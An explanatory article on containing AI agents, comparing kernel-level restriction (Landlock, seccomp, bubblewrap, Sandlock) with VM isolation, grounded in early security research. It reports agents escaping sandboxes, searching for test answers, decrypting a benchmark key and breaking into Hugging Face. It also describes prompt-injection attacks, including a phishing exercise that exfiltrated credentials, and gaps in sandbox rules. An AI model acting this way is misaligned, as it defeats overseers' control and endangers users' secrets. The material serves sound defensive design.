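# Two approaches to containing AI agents: restricting what they may do and isolating where they run

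## What does it mean to contain an AI agent, and how do the two approaches differ?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next one. Containing an agent means limiting what it can reach or affect, with the limits enforced from outside the model. Engineers do this in two broad ways. Restriction leaves the agent on a system it shares with other programs and enforces a policy on what it may do there. Isolation runs the agent in a separate execution domain, such as a virtual machine or its own computer, with few connections to anything else. Both ideas come from research on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s, and products for containing agents often combine them.

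### What an agent does on a computer

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with a fixed set of arguments. It might write a file, search the web or execute a shell command, which is a line of text that can start any program on the machine. The software around the model, called the runtime, assembles a list of messages from the user's request, standing instructions, tool descriptions and anything it has stored from earlier sessions, then sends the list to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, adds the output to the list and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, or after a set number of steps.

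The model only produces text, and the runtime acts on it, so the model never touches a file itself. This distinction matters little when the agent has a shell tool, because the model can then have the computer run almost anything, including programs it has just written or downloaded. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents under Linux, observes that coding agents routinely run commands, downloaded scripts and plugins that no human has reviewed. Containment therefore has to cover both the agent and any code it runs.

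Developers write security rules into an agent's instructions, but Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies those rules, and text it reads later can override them. Containment therefore puts the limits outside the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes a similar distinction between training, instructions and automatic classifiers, which shape what an agent tends to do, and containment, which governs what it is able to do. The company had also tried having people approve each action. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

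Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a project on a laptop. The laptop also holds an SSH key, a secret file that logs its holder in to the company's servers without a password. The agent has to read and change the project's files and run its tests. It also needs the package registry, a server from which the project downloads its libraries, and the model API, the network service through which the runtime reaches the model. It doesn't need the key. On an ordinary laptop it can read the key anyway, because it runs under the developer's account, and programs under that account can generally open the developer's files. Rights that a program has because of who runs it, whether or not its task needs them, are called ambient authority.

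In its guidance on sandboxing (a sandbox is any contained environment for running code), Anthropic treats both hiding the key and closing the network as necessary. A compromised agent could send the key out over an open network or, if the files were open, tamper with the system until it had a network connection. Many developers have neither limit in place. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal poll of 68 users of coding agents, drawn largely from the researcher's own network and university, in which fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox.

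### The kernel and the reference monitor

Almost everything the occupant does to the laptop goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, devices and the network. To open the SSH key, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks the account's rights and returns either access to the file or an error. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's survey of isolation techniques, and each is an entry point into code that every program on the machine shares.

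The attack surface is the code and interfaces that an occupant can reach, and so try to exploit. NIST's *attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, also includes points where an attacker can extract data, so a network connection that could carry the key away counts too. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a boundary to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* also includes firmware. "Trusted" here means only that the defender depends on it, so the laptop's firmware belongs to the trusted computing base even if the agent cannot reach it. For a program on a shared Linux system, the kernel makes up most of both the attack surface and the trusted computing base.

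In 1972, the US Air Force faced a version of the question of how good a kernel must be to deserve that position. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared that a legitimate user would write programs to take over the operating system. Such a user resembles an occupant, which is already inside and can run code of its choice. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. In the laptop case, the agent's row would have "read" and "write" under the project's files and a blank under the SSH key.

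Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, it is always invoked, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise there is no way to know that it works in every case. Hiring a team to try to break in is no substitute for this analysis and testing. Every such team Anderson knew of had broken in, and a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

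The report then applied these requirements to a real system, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor for input or output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counts as the reference monitor, it was far too big to check, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times. Linux kernel 7.2 has more than 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Lines are not instructions, and much of that code is drivers that a given laptop never loads, but with any reasonable allowance for these differences, Linux is still at least as large as the supervisor that Anderson judged hopeless to check.

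### What an agent may do, and what is within its reach

A restriction policy settles what a program may do. Isolation settles what is within its reach at all.

Under restriction, the SSH key stays on the same disk and under the same kernel as the agent, and a rule prevents the agent from accessing it. On Linux, the rule might come from Landlock, which limits the files and network ports a program can use, with help from seccomp, which filters the program's system calls. Under isolation, the developer gives the agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The developer copies the project into it but leaves the key outside, so no rule about the key is necessary. The developer relies instead on the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

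The two approaches fail differently. A program in a restricted environment may bypass the policy altogether if it finds a flaw in a part of the kernel that the policy still lets it reach. If a program takes over the kernel in a virtual machine, it is still inside the virtual machine, as Krzyzanowski (2025) explains in *Containment*, a set of university lecture notes. Krzyzanowski also warns that a compromised virtual machine is not much different from a compromised physical computer inside the organisation, and that it can attack whatever it can connect to.

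An easily undervalued advantage of restriction is that the agent works directly on the developer's files with the developer's own tools, so the finished fix is already where it belongs. With an isolated agent, someone has to bring the project in and take the fix out, and somebody has to control each connection used to do this.

Anderson's plan already included both designs. In the "shared operating system" approach, users work on one secure system built around a checking mechanism. In the "shared machine" approach, a small control program divides the hardware so that each user gets a virtual machine and can run any operating system on it. The plan also recommended looking at spreading the functions across physically separate computers.

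### Least privilege and the separation kernel

Restriction is based on least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its standard statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless it is explicitly granted, so anything the designer forgot stays inaccessible.

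Ordinary file permissions are poorly suited to confining a program. Krzyzanowski gives the example of a web server that should have access to only one directory. Conventional permissions cannot express that limit, so an administrator has to check the protections on every other file and hope that no user changes them. A restriction policy can deny the server access to everything outside the directory.

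The same 1975 paper also contains a good argument for isolation. Its principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the mechanisms that more than one user shares and all users depend on, because each one is a possible path for information between users and must satisfy every user. On most computers, the largest shared mechanism is the kernel. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the two approaches as compatible. They began with virtual machines that were completely isolated from one another, remarked that a user of such a system might as well have a private computer, and then relaxed that isolation step by step to allow controlled sharing.

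Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued instead for taking policy out of the kernel. Secure kernels of the time imposed one rule on the whole system, and practical software kept needing exemptions. Rushby's example is the program that queues documents for a printer, which runs at the highest level of secrecy because it has to read files at every level. The kernel's rule forbids programs at that level from changing anything at a lower level, so the program cannot delete lower-level files after printing them. The designers therefore exempt it. Every exemption enlarges the trusted computing base, because somebody must verify the exempted software along with the kernel.

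Rushby proposed imagining each component in its own box, with a few wires between the boxes. The policy about who may see what goes into the components that need it, such as a file server. A separation kernel, which contains none of this policy, runs all the boxes on one processor so that, to each component, the arrangement is indistinguishable from physically separate machines. One working kernel, built at a British defence laboratory, occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including data. It was small because it ran only a fixed number of fixed programs, each in a permanent area of memory, did no scheduling, and excluded devices that write directly to memory.

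A small kernel of this kind also makes it possible to prove that components can communicate only through their shared objects in memory. The proof "cuts the wires" on paper by replacing each shared object with two private ones. If the components are then isolated, the shared objects were the only channels between them. Isolation is defined for a machine that serves two components, Red and Black, and moves from state X to state Y when it carries out an operation for Red. Red's view of Y must be the same as if Red had run the operation on its own machine, and Black's view must not change, which Rushby writes as BLACKABS(X) = BLACKABS(Y). Four further conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

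Policy is still necessary. Two years later, in *A Distributed Secure System*, Rushby and Randell called separation and mediation "distinct logical concerns" and held that a secure system needs both. They proposed to dedicate each ordinary, untrusted computer to one level of secrecy and to apply the policy through a small trusted device placed between each computer and the network.

### Correctness and isolation

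In *three approaches to computer security*, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska (2008) distinguished security by correctness, which tries to produce software without bugs or malicious code, from security by isolation, which splits a system into pieces so that a compromised piece cannot affect the others. Engineers still use these terms. The third approach, obscurity, makes bugs harder to exploit, for instance by randomising where programs sit in memory. Rutkowska expected tools to eliminate programming errors eventually, perhaps in 50 years, but doubted that any tool could decide whether a given program behaves maliciously. The same doubt applies to AI agents, because they continually write new programs.

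Rutkowska counts some forms of restriction as isolation. Her examples of isolation include user accounts and the separate memory of each process, but these are forms of restriction because they leave every program on one kernel. She recognized that a bug in any one of hundreds of drivers can undo the separation that the kernel provides. She hoped that a thin hypervisor could provide that separation instead, but immediately asked how anyone would make sure that the hypervisor was not buggy. Isolation therefore still depends on correctness, though a large part of its appeal is that it reduces the amount of software that has to be correct.

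### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" causes a good deal of confusion in this field. In computer security, it means a token that names a resource and carries the right to use it, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket". In a system built entirely on such tokens, an agent with a token for the project folder but none for the SSH key cannot even request the key.

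Linux also uses the word "capability" for a set of flags that divide up the powers of the administrator account. The flag CAP_SYS_MODULE, for instance, lets a process load new code into the kernel, and it isn't tied to a particular file or device. AI companies use the word to mean a model's abilities. Anthropic does this throughout its article on containment, but it also calls a list of approved network addresses a "capability grant", which is much closer to the token sense.

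Landlock and seccomp attach rules to a process, and the kernel checks the process's requests against those rules. They are not capability systems in the strict sense, because the process presents no token.

### What the products do

Prasakis sorts the sandboxes sold for coding agents mainly by whether they share the host's kernel or run their own, and finds many of each. Some techniques fit neither group well. WebAssembly, a format for portable programs, gives code no system calls, only the functions that the host supplies.

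Individual products mix the approaches too. Anthropic runs code for its chat service in containers on its own servers, behind gVisor, a substitute kernel that handles most system calls itself. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can use a sandbox enforced by the user's operating system. Its desktop product for office work, Claude Cowork, isolates code by running it in a virtual machine. It connects that machine to a folder the user chooses, and restricts the agent through a policy that determines whether it may read, write or delete there.

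It also matters which parts of an agent are behind the boundary. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox built into Claude Code covers shell commands, while the agent's own file tools run directly on the host. If a developer uses the sandbox to block shell commands from reading the SSH key, the file tools' access to it still depends on Claude Code's separate permission settings. Running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine puts the file tools behind the boundary too. Any file the agent reads still goes to the model's provider, though, through the API connection that the agent needs in order to work.

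## Does the choice depend on whether the agent is careless, hijacked or hostile?

Engineers often disagree about how to contain an agent because they expect different behaviour from it. A designer records these expectations in a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what they can do, and which attacks the design doesn't try to stop. For AI agents, three kinds of behaviour matter most. A careless agent tries to do its task but causes harm through a mistake or an unwelcome shortcut. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider has placed where it will read them, an attack known as prompt injection. A hostile agent works against its containment, looking for flaws and perhaps hiding what it does.

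### Three sources of risk

Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harm begins. The first source is user misuse, which includes both deliberate harm and users asking the agent to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command they don't understand. The second is model misbehaviour, when the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. The third is outside attackers, who may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

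Better models do not necessarily reduce the second risk. Stronger models misread situations less often and make fewer obvious errors than weaker ones, but they are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. None of this requires intent to harm, but a sandbox that an agent escapes while trying to be helpful is still too weak to contain it.

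### The agent as a tricked helper

Sandlock is a restriction tool that uses Landlock and seccomp. Its developers see the typical dangerous agent as a helper that somebody has tricked, and they call an agent that cannot escape but can read every secret "merely isolated". Suppose the developer with the laptop moves the coding agent into a virtual machine, but gives that machine an open network connection and the whole home folder, including the SSH key. Text planted on a web page could then get the agent to send the key to a stranger, even if the hypervisor worked perfectly.

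According to *Sandlock*, a growing class of agent failures comes from untrusted data, whereas older sandboxes were designed to contain untrusted code. The danger is greatest when one agent can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta".

Others with no stake in Sandlock make much the same point. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on checking an agent's actions at the edge of its sandbox, notes that isolation limits where an agent's effects can reach but not how the agent uses the access it has. It describes an injected agent as a confused deputy, a program that serves an attacker while staying within its legitimate authority. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym reservation agent whose permissions determined which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

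The Sandlock developers are arguing for their own tool, and their threat model suits it. The paper's lead author works at Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock. The design trusts the host's kernel and treats kernel flaws as out of scope, so it offers no guarantee against an agent that attacks the kernel. It also excludes side channels, which leak information through such things as timing.

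The "merely isolated" argument is also weaker against virtual machines in general than against one careless way of using them, since the developer could have left the key outside. Restriction doesn't solve the problem by itself either. *Sandlock* concedes that confining a single process cannot break up the trifecta, because a legitimate step in an agent's work often needs all three parts. The paper proposes splitting the task into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access. A developer could split it between several virtual machines in the same way, though this would take more time and setup.

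### The agent as an adversary

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), who are also arguing for their own design, start from the opposite assumption in *Airlock*. They argue that training a model to behave or scanning for injected text reduces the risk but guarantees nothing, so a designer has to treat the agent as potentially malicious. Their adversary may control the agent from the outset, may already have escaped the agent's sandbox and taken over the kernel of its virtual machine, and may have help from a malicious host. They trust only the hardware, its firmware and a second virtual machine that holds the policy.

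This worry became less theoretical in 2026. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped the company's training and evaluation systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green also describes how agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and these instructions changed the behaviour of the agents that read them. Those agents are hard to classify as hijacked or hostile, because another agent's misbehaviour reached them as a prompt injection.

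An ordinary virtual machine may not be enough if the agent is assumed to be hostile. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a finding from the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain a modern agent with strong hacking abilities. This is a reason to choose stronger isolation with fewer features. It doesn't support relying on a shared kernel instead, since that usually exposes more attack surface.

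### What each threat model leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of remote services that the agent has permission to use. Their design also doesn't establish the intent behind an action that the policy allows, or remove every covert channel (a way of passing information through something never meant to carry it). The first two gaps matter for a hijacked agent because it can do most of its damage with permitted actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a scenario from a public competition in which planted text instructs an agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. This attack leaks no secrets and doesn't require the agent to escape its isolated environment. Removing the agent's permission to change messages would stop it from marking the email as read, but it could still leave the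 deadline out of its summary.

The Sandlock threat model has the opposite gap, since it does not cover an agent that attacks the kernel itself. Most agents will probably never do this, but the risk also depends on how much harm an attack could cause, and an agent that takes over a kernel could do far more damage than one that leaks a file.

A tricked agent can also be dangerous, because an attacker can use planted text to instruct it to attack the system it runs on, as well as to send off a key. Such an instruction was of little use when models were poor at finding flaws. If the model is good at finding them, whoever hijacks the agent gets a skilled hacker already inside the sandbox. So even if nearly every harmful agent is a hijacked one, it doesn't follow that a designer can ignore kernel flaws.

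The incidents of summer 2026 offer some support to both camps. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, which is the kind of behavior the hostile threat model assumes. In most of these cases, though, the models got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials, and Sandlock's developers warn about leaving such secrets within an agent's reach.

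### What model defences catch

Defences inside the model can block most prompt injections, but not all. In May 2026, Anthropic published results from a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Single attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt to earlier failures, they succeeded about 5–6% of the time.

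Repetition alone could account for the increase, so the attacker needs no great skill. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and n at 100, that is about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, perhaps because 0.1% is rounded or because some targets resist every attempt. A 0.1% failure rate is impressive for one attack, but it is a weak guarantee for an agent that reads thousands of web pages and messages, some of them from people who can keep trying.

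Such percentages also depend on how much help the test gives the attacker. In the public competition, a different test, attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* acknowledges that real attackers usually know less.

Anthropic gives a separate figure for carelessness. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they run and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

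In a phishing exercise in February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among some routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

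The runs show that the model's defences offered almost no protection against this particular prompt. The 96% figure isn't a general success rate for phishing, because every run repeated the same prompt, written by someone who knew the product, and none measured how many employees would fall for the email.

Defences in the model rely heavily on what the user wants, so the source of an instruction matters. When a web page tells an agent to send credentials somewhere, a model or classifier can detect that the user never asked for it. In the exercise, the user had typed the request, so there was nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Anthropic later shared the prompt on its internal Slack. Someone there pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the same text could now reach an agent with no user involved.

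Anthropic concludes that only two measures would have stopped the theft: keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach, and blocking the upload by controlling outgoing traffic (egress). Both work no matter who asks for the theft, because limits in the environment don't depend on judging the request. Restriction and isolation can each provide both measures, so the exercise is strong evidence for containment but doesn't favour one approach over the other.

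### The falling price of an attack

Which approach to prefer depends more on how likely the agent is to find a flaw in the boundary, and security designers used to judge that partly by how much effort an attack would take. Saltzer and Schroeder called this the work factor, and advised designers to compare the effort of getting round a mechanism with the attacker's resources. For example, there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, enough to discourage someone typing them in by hand but not someone with a computer that tries a million a second. They admitted that nobody could reliably estimate how long it would take to find a mistake in how a protection mechanism was implemented. In practice, finding one took scarce and expensive experts, so an ordinary company could hope that nobody would spend weeks of expert time on its sandbox.

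Anthropic advises preferring established hypervisors and system-call filters to custom components for a similar reason, which is that the established ones have survived far more attempts to break them. This is a sound way to choose between old and new software, and the components that failed at Anthropic were ones it had built itself. But people made nearly all of those attempts, so surviving them is weaker evidence that the software can contain an agent that can search for flaws faster and for longer.

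The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly estimated the cost of one kind of attack using Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated company network, that a model tries to break into. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has no deliberately planted way in and that the models that solved it had no human help. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A second set of scores, from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, covers attacks on real software and hardware in a test called FrontierCyber. All three models come from OpenAI.

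| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, runs solved | none | all 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy, median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Zero Energy, median cost | – | $429 | $168 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | – |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | – |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | – |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |

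At these prices, an attacker can afford many attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of success is a poor use of an expert's week, but by the formula above, 100 independent attempts raise the chance to about 63%, provided that nobody notices the earlier failures. Running copies in parallel also saves time. The fastest of the 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median, so somebody who started all 12 together would have gained access in that time. At the median price, the 12 runs would cost about $2,000.

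The scores call for caution because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a company network is also a different task from breaking out of a sandbox. The models were told to attack, so the results measure ability and are weak evidence of whether an agent would attack unprompted. This matters less for a hijacked agent, because the attacker supplies the prompt. The elite row shows that some targets were still beyond both models that Irregular tested.

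Outside the laboratory, AI has so far mostly made attacks cheaper and more numerous. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These attacks are faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper, but they did not use any new weaknesses.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Many of those flaws were probably in code that a well-restricted agent could never reach. A developer who contains an agent on a shared kernel is protected from the rest only after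 installing the fixes. Until then, an attacker can learn from the published fixes where to look.

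## How does policy on a shared kernel restrict an agent?

Suppose text planted on a web page has hijacked the coding agent on the laptop, and the agent runs a shell command to print the SSH key. The command runs under the developer's account, so ordinary file permissions let it read the key. Restriction adds more checks inside the kernel, any of which can block the read.

### The path of one system call

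To open the key, the program puts a number that identifies the system call into a register, a small store inside the processor. Other registers hold the arguments, including a flag for read access and a pointer, which is the address in the program's own memory where the file's name begins. The program then executes an instruction that hands control to the kernel.

When a program asks to open a file, the kernel first runs any seccomp filters that apply to the program. These can check only the call number and the values in the registers. If they refuse the call, the code for opening files never runs. If they allow it, the kernel copies the file name out of the program's memory and follows the path folder by folder. Namespaces determine which folders exist for this program. If the home folder isn't among them, the kernel reports that a file there doesn't exist. Otherwise it checks the account's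 ordinary permissions and then Landlock's rules, and opens the file only if both allow it.

If a call to open a file succeeds, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for later reads and writes. Landlock doesn't repeat its check for those reads and writes. According to the kernel's guide, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), its file rules also don't apply to files opened before the policy took effect. The program that starts the agent therefore has to close any sensitive files first.

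### Filtering calls with seccomp

Most programs never use many of Linux's system calls. Seccomp lets a program install a filter, a tiny program that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter can have the kernel carry out the call, log it, return an error or kill the program. It can also pause the program and pass the decision to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. Child processes inherit the filter. A program can add more filters later, and if their results differ, the kernel applies the strictest one.

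A seccomp filter cannot follow a pointer, so it cannot read a file name passed to a system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this limit protects against a common weakness of call filters, the time-of-check to time-of-use race. If a filter did read the file name, another thread of the same program could change it after the check and before the kernel used it.

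Seccomp cannot distinguish the SSH key from a project file, because system calls pass both file names as pointers, which it cannot follow. It can block network sockets altogether, because the socket type is passed as a plain number, but it cannot allow connections to one server and refuse the rest. The Linux kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers.

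A program without administrator rights can install a filter only after giving up the ability to gain privileges by starting another program. An agent under a filter installed this way can't use `sudo`, the usual command for acting as administrator.

It is hard to say how much of the kernel a filter blocks access to. Blocking 170 of Linux's roughly 340 system calls doesn't necessarily halve the attack surface, because some calls lead to far more code than others. For example, ioctl carries commands to device drivers, which make up much of Linux's code. The kernel documentation recommends filtering to reduce the exposed surface but gives no figure for the reduction. The number of blocked calls is easy to report, but a better measure would be the amount of kernel code the program can still reach, or the number of past flaws the filter would have made unreachable.

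### What Landlock covers

Landlock restricts access to objects such as files and leaves the filtering of system calls to seccomp, a division that the Linux kernel documentation lists among Landlock's guiding principles. A program imposes Landlock rules on itself, without administrator rights. Neither the program nor anything it then starts can remove the rules, though either can add stricter ones. The agent doesn't have to cooperate, because a small launcher restricts itself and then starts the agent, which inherits the rules.

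Each set of rules lists the kinds of action it controls, such as reading files. The kernel denies those actions except where a rule allows them. A developer who allows reading only in the project folder therefore doesn't need a separate rule to stop the agent from reading a key stored elsewhere.

| Area | What Landlock can limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading, writing, running, creating, deleting and moving, folder by folder | Looking up a file's size and dates; changing its permissions or owner; using files already open |
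| Network | TCP and UDP traffic, by port number | The choice of host at the other end; other protocols |
| Other programs | Sending them signals; connecting to their local sockets | Sockets already connected |
| Privileges | Use of Linux's administrator flags; creating or joining namespaces | Namespaces the program is already in |

The rules Landlock supports depend on the kernel version. The last row comes from version 12 of Landlock's interface, which Salaün describes in the October 2026 edition of the guide. The June edition, for Linux 7.2, includes the UDP rules but not the privilege rules. Older kernels support fewer rules, and Landlock had no network rules before version 4 of its interface.

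On the laptop, Landlock can stop the agent from reading the SSH key, but not from checking that the key exists or changing its permissions. Seccomp could block the call that changes permissions, but only for every file at once, because the call passes the file's name as a pointer, which seccomp can't follow. Build tools often need that call to make a script executable.

The larger gap is in Landlock's network rules. Encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443, so a rule that lets the agent reach the package registry on that port also lets it reach nearly every other website. To close this gap, Landlock must be combined with a tool that can check a connection's destination.

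### Namespaces, bubblewrap and Seatbelt

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of some resource, such as the file tree, the network or the list of running programs. On Linux, Claude Code uses Bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program in new namespaces where it can see only chosen folders. According to Anthropic's documentation for the sandbox, each command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the real network. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks the name of each host against a list of allowed hosts. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, cannot connect even to hosts on the list.

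Anthropic calls these limits filesystem and network isolation. They are still restriction, since the commands share the laptop's kernel.

Salaün is sceptical of namespaces as a security tool because they weren't meant for access control, they lack fine-grained rules, and their complexity can itself cause security problems, especially when untrusted programs can manipulate them. The main worry is the user namespace, which any program can normally create. Inside it, the program holds every administrator flag. Those powers apply only within the namespace, but they let the program use parts of the kernel that it otherwise couldn't reach.

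Bubblewrap needs user namespaces to build its sandbox. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has blocked bubblewrap from creating them by default since 24.04. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to add an exception that covers bubblewrap but not the commands it runs, which seems a sensible compromise.

Bubblewrap may also be unnecessary. The kernel developer Jarkko Sakkinen rebuilt Anthropic's whole file policy with Landlock. With Landlock and a small seccomp supervisor, he also rebuilt its network policy, except for the lists of allowed and denied domains.

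On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the operating system that restricts a program to the operations its profile permits. By default, it blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. It also blocks Apple Events, the messages one Mac application uses to control another. A developer can allow Apple Events so that commands can open a browser, but Anthropic warns that commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

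### A policy for the laptop

A policy for the whole coding agent on the laptop, running under Linux with a recent Landlock, could have six rules:

1. The agent may read and run the system's programs and libraries but change nothing there (Landlock).
2. It may read and write the project folder and one temporary folder (Landlock).
3. Inside the project, it may not change settings files or scripts that other programs run automatically (bubblewrap, which can make them read-only).
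4. It has no network connection except through a proxy, which forwards traffic only to the package registry and the model API (a network namespace and the proxy).
5. It may not send signals or connect to programs outside the sandbox, other than the proxy (Landlock).
6. It may not load code into the kernel, create namespaces or use the debugging interface to control other programs (seccomp).

The policy doesn't list the SSH key, the browser's saved passwords, or the cloud credentials that the developer set up two years ago and forgot. Fail-safe defaults still keep the agent from reading them, because nothing grants it access to the rest of the home folder.

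The third rule is needed because Landlock rules only grant access. Once one rule grants access to the project folder, another in the same set can't deny access to a file inside it. Without the third rule, the agent could edit a script that Git runs automatically, and the script would run with the developer's full rights when they later made a commit.

The fifth rule also protects the key. Many developers run a helper program called ssh-agent, which keeps the unlocked key in memory and uses it on behalf of programs that connect to its socket. An AI agent that could connect to that socket could use the key without reading the key file.

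These rules are fixed before the agent starts, so some are looser than they need to be. The agent needs the registry to install libraries but not to run the tests, yet the rules allow access throughout. The agent also has to be able to change the project, so the policy doesn't prevent it from deleting the developer's work.

### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

Sandlock tries to deal with both problems. It puts every rule that can be settled in advance into Landlock or seccomp, where the kernel applies it directly. A supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing at the time, such as the address it is connecting to. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can apply a rule safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

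When a restricted program tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and then uses that copy to make the connection itself through a duplicate of the program's socket. The program can't redirect the connection by changing the address after the check, because the supervisor doesn't read the original again.

A call that starts a new program is harder to check, because the kernel has to read its arguments from the original memory. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could change that memory while the supervisor inspects the arguments. If Sandlock can't freeze them all, it denies the call.

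The host application can use these events to tighten the policy partway through a task, for example by removing network access when the test runner starts. *Sandlock* treats the name of a command only as a signal, because hostile code can get around a rule against the download tool curl by renaming the tool or writing its own. Removing network access blocks downloads whichever tool the code uses.

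Sandlock can also write a program's file changes to a separate layer, where the developer can inspect them before applying or discarding them. This would protect the project from careless deletion, but it can't retrieve anything the agent has already sent over the network.

Salaün objects to supervisors of this kind in general. A process that enforces rules on the kernel's resources from outside the kernel can lose races, or misjudge what the kernel will do because it reproduces the kernel's logic imperfectly. Sakkinen also worries about races, and worries more about an agent's reaction speed than its intelligence. Sandlock handles races well but is more vulnerable to misjudging the kernel, particularly where its supervisor redirects file operations to the separate layer and so has to reproduce part of the kernel's work.

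The developers measured start-up times on an ordinary Linux machine with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, which accounted for about 5 of them. Docker, the most widely used container software, took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. An agent that ran 30 commands a minute, each in a new container, would spend about eight seconds of every minute waiting for Docker. The comparison somewhat overstates Sandlock's advantage, because a developer can start one container and keep it running for a whole session.

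They also tested Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 50 clients sending 100,000 requests.

| | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Network round trip, supervisor checking each message | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds |

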